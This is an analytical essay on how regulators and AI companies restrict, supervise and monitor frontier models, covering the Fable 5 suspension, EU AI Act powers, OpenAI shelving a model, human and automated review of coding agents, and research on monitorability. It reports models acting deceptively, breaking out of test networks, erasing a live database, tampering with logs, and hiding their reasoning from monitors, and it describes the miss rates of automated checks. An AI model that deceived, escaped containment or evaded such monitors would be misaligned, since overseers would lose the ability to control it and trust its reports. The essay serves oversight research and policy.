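Anthropic had to explain its safeguards to the Commerce Department and show how it would improve them. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new versions, and Anthropic says they found both extraordinarily strong. The scrutiny was real, but if the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear why they justified an emergency order.

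The government explained much less. Its letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, and Just Security noted that officials had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. In Bovens's terms, the government (the forum) passed judgement on Anthropic (the actor) before telling it exactly what it had to answer for.

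Anthropic lost sales of its best models for about two and a half weeks. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors now knew that the government could switch off its main product overnight. While the ban was in force, one forecasting company, FutureSearch, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%.

The suspension also harmed customers, though nobody had accused them of wrongdoing. Legion, an American legal software start-up, had developers in Canada and had built its work around Fable 5. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion sued the US government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Plaintiffs have reason to use strong language, but less severe disruption was probably widespread. Greenberg Traurig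 advised companies to identify every tool that might call the suspended models, including automated ones, and to check whether contracts or industry rules allowed a substitute.

The order may have affected developers it didn't name. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Because the government had just switched off one company's models, other companies may feel pressure to comply with such requests even without an explicit threat. That pressure could make developers more careful, but it also lets officials license models, a power Congress never voted to give them.

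Dario Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Anthropic objected to the process, which it wanted to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic was under sanction, so its complaint was self-interested, but it is reasonable to expect such a process from Bovens's forum.

### The European Commission's powers

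European rules allow for more explanation before regulators restrict a model. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

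Article 93 of the act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission may hold talks with the developer before making a request, and if the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. It can fine a developer that ignores a request.

Developers also get some protection. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a passage of the act that gives developers further rights under EU product law. These include the right to know the exact grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, to respond before it takes effect, an opportunity Anthropic did not have on 12 June.

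To fine a developer, the Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Article 93 doesn't require proof of fault for a model's withdrawal, so the Commission could restrict a dangerous model while still investigating whether anyone had been careless.

An early test of these powers involves the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's questions cover security, including whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

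Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could follow in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission wants to know whether the break-ins affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think the exemption covers the companies' tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Even if the act applies, withdrawing the models may be the wrong remedy. One of Anthropic's was an unreleased research model, so it wasn't on the market to be withdrawn. Withdrawing the others would have punished Anthropic without closing the test network's connection to the internet. A better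 restriction would stop a developer from running hacking tests until an outside inspector had checked that the network was isolated.

The Commission also needs enough staff to use its powers. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

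### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI restricted a model without being ordered to. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that it had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

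Shelving a model before release is much easier on users than switching it off afterwards, because nobody has built a business around it yet. OpenAI bore most of the burden itself. It was also concerned about the model's propensities rather than its capabilities. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. It could have released the model anyway, and no outsider could have demanded an explanation. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. The decision was responsible, but OpenAI would have been accountable only if it had been required to report its test results to someone who could overrule it.

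### The four questions applied

| Case | Names a responsible party? | Requires an explanation? | Imposes a cost on that party? | Repairs the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC deletion orders | Yes | Partly, since companies can settle without admitting anything | Yes, but sometimes a small one | Stops further use, but doesn't compensate victims |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | Yes | Yes, to the privacy regulator | Yes, about ten weeks without new downloads | Partly, through destruction of the transferred data |
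| Fable 5 | Yes, Anthropic | Yes, to the government, mostly after the order | Yes, but customers paid too | No known victims, though Anthropic blocked the technique |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, by OpenAI's own choice | No | Yes, by OpenAI's own choice | No reported harm from the model |
| Planned EU investigations | Yes | Yes, with fines for refusing | Only if the Commission imposes a penalty | Not by themselves |

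An order restricting a model has to name a company, because somebody has to receive it. Whether anyone also learns what went wrong and what must be fixed depends more on the procedure around the restriction than on the restriction itself. South Korea's regulator used its suspension of DeepSeek to find out what the company had done with people's data, and then told it what to correct. Without that investigation, DeepSeek would have lost some new users but would not have explained what it had done.

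### The case for restriction

Restricting a model is fast. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving the letter, whereas in December the Commission was still reading replies about the summer's break-ins. A court case could take years. If a model is helping people attack hospitals, a regulator can't wait to find out whether the cause was a bug, a skilled criminal or a misaligned goal.

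A suspension also gives the developer a strong reason to fix the problem, because doing so gets its product back. Anthropic had a new classifier ready in less than three weeks. A fine punishes a company for what it has done but doesn't necessarily make the product safer right away. Liability is weakest when a developer could never pay for the damage its model might cause, but a regulator can still suspend that model.

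As a hypothetical example, suppose a suspension costs a developer and its customers a combined $10 million a day, and a flaw might let someone carry out an attack that does $5 billion of damage. An 18-day suspension would cost $180 million, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the attack by more than 3.6 percentage points. A regulator could reasonably act on that basis while the facts were still uncertain. But if attackers can do the same thing with eight other models, the suspension barely lowers the chance of an attack. Anthropic says this was the case with Fable 5.

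### The case against restriction

A suspension may cost customers more than it costs the developer. In another invented example, a customer pays $100 a day for a model that is worth $300 a day to her, and serving her costs the developer $40. If the model is suspended, she loses $200 a day and the developer loses $60. If she switches to the developer's older model, which is worth $250 a day to her and has the same price and running cost, she still loses $50 a day and the developer loses nothing. Anthropic kept selling its older models throughout the Fable 5 suspension, so the company probably kept some of the money that customers would have spent on Fable 5.

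A fine of $60 a day would hurt the developer as much as the original suspension without hurting the customer. It wouldn't remove the danger, though, so a regulator might need both the fine and the suspension.

Suspending a model does not compensate the people it has harmed. If Fable 5 had helped someone empty another person's bank account, suspending the model would not have returned the money. The victim would still have had to sue for damages and prove whatever the law required.

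Restriction also works badly once copies of a model are in circulation. No order to Zhipu could remove GLM-5.3 from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can only function where there are physical chokepoints. This is right about open-weight models but too strong for models that run on a company's servers, as the Fable 5 order showed. Suspensions therefore fall hardest on developers who have kept control of their models, even when a model that nobody can recall is nearly as dangerous.

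The developer's conduct may also go unexamined. The government restored Fable 5 because Anthropic had improved its safeguards and made promises. No public finding settled whether Anthropic had been wrong to refuse to withdraw the model, or whether the government had overreacted to a minor flaw. Once the model was back, neither side had much reason to pursue the question.

Developers might also become less willing to look for problems. Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins, disclosed what it found and now faces a possible EU investigation. The investigation may be justified, but another company might respond by searching less carefully. A legal duty to report serious incidents, with much heavier penalties for hiding them, would make it riskier for companies to stay silent.

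Some of these faults come from how governments have used suspensions and would be fairly easy to correct. A law could require written reasons on the day of the order and make the order expire after a few weeks unless an independent body renewed it. It could also require the developer to refund customers who had already paid and to publish an account of what went wrong within a fixed time after getting its model back. Such a law would have required Anthropic to explain its refusal and the Commerce Department to explain why it was alarmed.

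## Supervising error-prone systems instead

A government that suspends a model stops its good work as well as its bad work. People rarely respond to each other's mistakes this way. A junior doctor may prescribe the wrong dose, so a pharmacist checks her prescriptions, a senior doctor approves the risky ones, and she gets more authority as her record improves. Supporters of supervision would manage AI similarly. They would let a model be as capable as its developer can make it, limit what it may do without approval, and stop or correct its bad actions.

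### The case for supervision

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the best-known version of this view. It argues that people can and should keep control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. "Normal" doesn't mean unimportant here, since the paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI. Auditors would test a system before a company relied on it, monitors would alert someone when it behaved unexpectedly, and circuit breakers would stop it automatically. Under the principle of least privilege, which comes from computer security, each system would get only the access its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies have good commercial reasons to adopt these controls, because a badly controlled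 system makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They also fear that policies to keep powerful AI from most people would concentrate power and leave society less resilient.

The case against limiting capability is strongest for errors. The most capable agents broke the fewest rules in Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests, so a company that chose a weaker agent would probably give its reviewers more mistakes to catch.

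Supervision also shares the main advantage of a capability limit, which is that it can work whatever the cause of the harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous. The agent might be overeager and exceed its instructions, misjudge what a command will affect, follow malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. In all four cases, "the defense is to block the action," so a supervisor can stop an agent from deleting a live database without knowing why it tried.

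A supervisor can also let an agent delete a test database and stop it from deleting a live one, whereas removing its ability to delete databases would prevent both. Supervisors can keep a log of what the agent proposed, who approved it and what they knew at the time, so a court or client can ask the company why its checks failed. The company might still blame an overworked employee for approving the wrong command.

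Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or policing, so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Ordinary coding agents generally don't count as high-risk, so Article 14 usually wouldn't cover a company that gave one access to its customer database, even after those dates.

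### How much gets past a supervisor

The number of mistakes that nobody catches is

uncaught errors = tasks × error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose a model does 100 tasks a day and gets 5% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. One error a day gets through. The company then buys a better model that gets only 1% wrong and gives it 1,000 tasks. The reviewers relax because they so rarely find anything, and they catch only 40% of the errors. Six now get through. This table adds two other possibilities (all the figures are invented):

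| | Tasks a day | Error rate | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 5% | 80% | 1 |
| Better model, relaxed reviewers | 1,000 | 1% | 40% | 6 |
| Better model, careful reviewers | 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 2 |
| Old model, given all the work | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |

The better model does more total harm only because the company gives it ten times as much work. Even with relaxed reviewers, it is safer per task than the old model, with 0.6 errors getting through per hundred tasks instead of 1. If the company had needed all 1,000 tasks done anyway, keeping the old model would have been the worst choice. This is a good argument against weakening a model to prevent errors, but it also shows that total harm can rise while each task gets safer.

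The company may not be able to afford careful review of 1,000 tasks a day. At five minutes each, 100 tasks take one reviewer just over eight hours, while 1,000 take about 83 hours, more than ten people's daily work. If the company's single reviewer checked a random tenth of the tasks, she would catch only 8% of the errors, and about nine a day would get through.

Rare errors are also harder to notice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewing an agent's work is a different task, but if the same effect occurs there, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as models make fewer of them.

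The best reply is that some errors matter more than others. If only 50 of the 1,000 tasks could do permanent damage, one person could check all 50 in just over four hours and rely on backups and complaints to deal with errors in the rest. But the company would have to know which tasks are dangerous. Claude Opus 5 erased a live database after mistaking it for a test copy, and a system that sorted tasks by risk could make the same mistake.

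### How well people supervise

Experts often approve a machine's mistakes in their own field. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten practice cases with correct suggestions, the radiologists rated 40 more, and the researchers had made 12 of those suggestions wrong. This is how often the radiologists gave the right rating:

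| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In clinical work, radiologists know that a mistake could harm a patient, which may make them more careful than they were in the experiment.

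In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people were better at the task, and to fall short of it when the AI was. This is discouraging for people supervising a system that outperforms them, because they may overrule it when it is right and accept its answer when it is wrong. However, the experiments predate today's agents, and most involved single judgements. A person can tell a coding agent not to touch the live database even if they can't write better code than it does.

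In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the people overseeing them. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the decision. His criticism applies to parts of Article 14, since telling overseers to remain aware of automation bias is not much use if awareness doesn't prevent it.

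Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, up from an earlier figure of 93%. Approving most requests is reasonable when most commands are harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

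An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic sells the product and wanted to make the automated check its default, so other researchers should repeat the study. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. But indifference alone doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, and real users show signs of the same fatigue. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

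Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Plans may be wrong more often, but users also understand what they are being asked to judge, which is whether the plan does what they want. Companies should probably ask people for fewer decisions and save their attention for ones like these.

### Software as the supervisor

In Claude Code's automatic mode, harmless actions such as reading a file go ahead without a check. Riskier actions go to a fast filter, and a second stage reasons more carefully about anything the filter flags. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might mislead the check. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

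When Anthropic introduced the system, it reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The check also missed about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice that. The fast filter alone missed fewer cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, which most users would not tolerate for long.

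In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. People misunderstand each other in the same way, and making the agent less capable wouldn't make the instruction clearer.

In later use, Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with deliberately malicious actions. The check missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved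 it and 7% afterwards.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is somewhat at odds with the testers' results. It makes much less sense for a reviewer on the sixtieth request of the afternoon than for one who sees one important change a day and has time to study it.

### Oversight of Anthropic's own agents

Anthropic also has to supervise the agents that help build its models. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) notes that these agents may delegate dozens of tasks to other agents, and that the company worries about people letting AI make the consequential decisions. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to measure how well a company oversees such agents.

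According to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work that month, though none of the work was fully autonomous. Automated monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

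With only fifty human reviews a week for 30,000 agents, software does nearly all of this supervision. That isn't necessarily bad, given how poorly the human testers did. But the arrangement's safety then depends on how many dangerous actions the monitors miss, and the figures don't include that.

A blocking rate of 0.002% is one action in 50,000. Monitors would block that many if agents attempted something dangerous once in 40,000 actions and the monitors caught 80% of the attempts. They would also block that many if agents attempted something dangerous once in 5,000 actions and the monitors caught only 10%, but 36 times as many dangerous actions would get through. Park says outsiders would need Anthropic to publish its detection rate for known kinds of misbehaviour, and independent testers to attack the monitors.

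Anthropic has promised to let in outside evaluators, who will monitor figures like these, and this should help. Publishing the measurements is already a step towards accountability, and few other companies have given outsiders figures they can question.

### When models outgrow their supervisors

Supervision becomes harder when the supervisor can't follow what the model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor may look at a model's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both. Written reasoning is especially useful because it can reveal a bad plan before the model acts on it.

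In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI development could weaken oversight. The institute has since tested frontier models for the properties that make monitoring possible. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Broadly, recent models can solve harder problems than earlier ones without writing out their reasoning, are better at leaving things out of that reasoning when told to, and more often get past monitors that check only their actions.

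OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, partly because models with lower pretraining loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. Falling loss therefore weakens one of the main ways of supervising models, which is a more specific justification for Pachocki's proposed cap on loss than a general fear of capable models.

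A more capable model may still behave better. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, points out that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. If models attempt fewer bad actions but monitors catch a smaller share of them, total harm could rise or fall, and it would be harder to find out which.

Models' awareness of tests makes this worse. In one test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model may not have believed that it was, and even if it did, that wouldn't show that it behaved well only because of the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites more direct evidence from Anthropic's own audit that awareness affects behaviour. An automated judge,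 using readings of the model's internal signals, linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying how much these choices changed the model's behaviour, or whether they made it better or worse.

Supervisors might plant opportunities for a model to do something dangerous, to measure how often it misbehaves and how often their monitors notice. If the model can tell these tests from real work, the results might be reassuring but not apply to its real work. A model that always suspected it was being watched might instead behave well all the time.

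AISI still finds monitoring valuable, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs, their written reasoning remained transparent. However, AISI saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, makes a related criticism. Laboratories quickly tightened their test environments after the summer's break-ins, but she argues that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what models can do. A locked-down environment limits a model's permissions, but a company that can't see what the model is doing may not notice when those limits fail.

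These findings are the best evidence against relying on supervision alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods worked for earlier technologies partly because technologies such as electricity don't behave differently depending on who is inspecting them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that they are deeply wrong to think people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It adds that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. It allows that their policy conclusions may still be correct for other reasons, so someone can reject their picture of AI and share their dislike of broad restrictions.

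### Systems that nobody can make safe by watching

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more general argument against supervision in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought serious accidents were unavoidable in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions allow small failures to combine in ways that nobody planned for or can easily see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to intervene. Supervisors of such a system may not understand a failure until it is too late to stop it.

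His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested it had closed, because the light only showed that the valve had received the signal to close. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. The operators were watching the whole time, but they thought there was too much water in the system and reduced the emergency cooling when the reactor needed more, and part of the core melted.

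Perrow doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, since every device adds parts that can fail and interact. He also argued that an organisation can't easily give operators the freedom to improvise, which complex failures require, while making everyone follow strict procedures immediately, which tight coupling requires. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, tolerate some other risky technologies under tighter restrictions, and improve the rest.

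Perrow's critics pointed to organisations that run dangerous, complex systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited this record to training, backup systems and a culture in which junior staff report problems. Perrow's argument therefore works better as a warning about certain designs than as a law that supervision must fail. It is also hard to disprove, because a long run without an accident doesn't show that none will happen.

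A single coding agent working on a copy of a program is not very tightly coupled, because it can wait for approval and people can undo most of its changes. Thousands of agents that share live systems and assign each other work are much closer to the tightly coupled systems Perrow feared. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand running software units and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automated check caught it, but a person reviewing the commands might have been too slow to catch it.

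Perrow would redesign such a system or do without it, and using a less capable model does neither. A weaker agent with the same access could cause the same cascade, perhaps more often. Backups, waiting periods and separate permissions for each agent would loosen the coupling, as Luuk's authorisation delays would. Perrow supports limiting capability only where the capability itself makes a system too complex to understand or too fast to stop. That may be true of AI systems that do most of the work of building their successors.

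### Raising capability only as fast as supervision

A middle position would let capability rise only as fast as people can supervise it. Under Pachocki's proposal, for example, developers would pass each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A single company could apply the same idea to its own use of AI, and the formula for uncaught errors gives a rough idea of how that would work.

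Suppose a company does 1,000 tasks a day with a model that makes errors on 1% of them. The company catches 80% of the errors and has decided that it can tolerate the two a day that get through. A new model makes errors on only 0.5%, and managers want to give it 10,000 tasks a day. That would produce 50 errors a day, so the company would have to catch 96% of them to stay at two. If it can still catch only 80%, it should give the new model no more than 2,000 tasks a day until its checks improve. The company would still double its output, and it wouldn't have to weaken the model.

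In this example, the company keeps its supervision adequate by limiting the model's permissions. That is usually enough for errors, because a model that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to exceed its authority. Limiting permissions is less reassuring when a capable model might deliberately get around the limits. The developer then has a reason to limit the model's capability until the developer can show that its monitors would catch such an attempt. Ideally, the developer should show this before training the model, because even internal use of a finished model is a risk.

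A sensible rule would require stronger evidence where mistakes could do more harm. A company could use the best available model after only ordinary testing for work that it can check later and undo. It would need much better evidence before letting the model change medical records, move large sums of money or train its successor. This is closer to how a hospital treats its doctors than a general cap on what models can do or a requirement that a human approve everything.

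Supervision also benefits from capable models. The checks on Claude Code are language models, and a cap that kept them weak would make it harder to supervise agents people already use. A developer could give a new model to its monitoring team before releasing it to everyone else. That would help only if the model were trustworthy enough to be a monitor, which is part of what the developer would still be trying to find out.

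The hardest part is measuring the share of dangerous actions that supervisors miss. Planted errors show only how often supervisors catch the kinds of failure that testers thought to plant, and a model that recognises the test may not fail in its usual way. A developer that wants to release its next model also has a reason to plant easy errors. Outside testers should therefore choose the errors and compare the results with incidents discovered later. If they found supervision falling further behind with each generation of models, the rule would become a general cap on what models can do, and it would work only if rivals obeyed it too.
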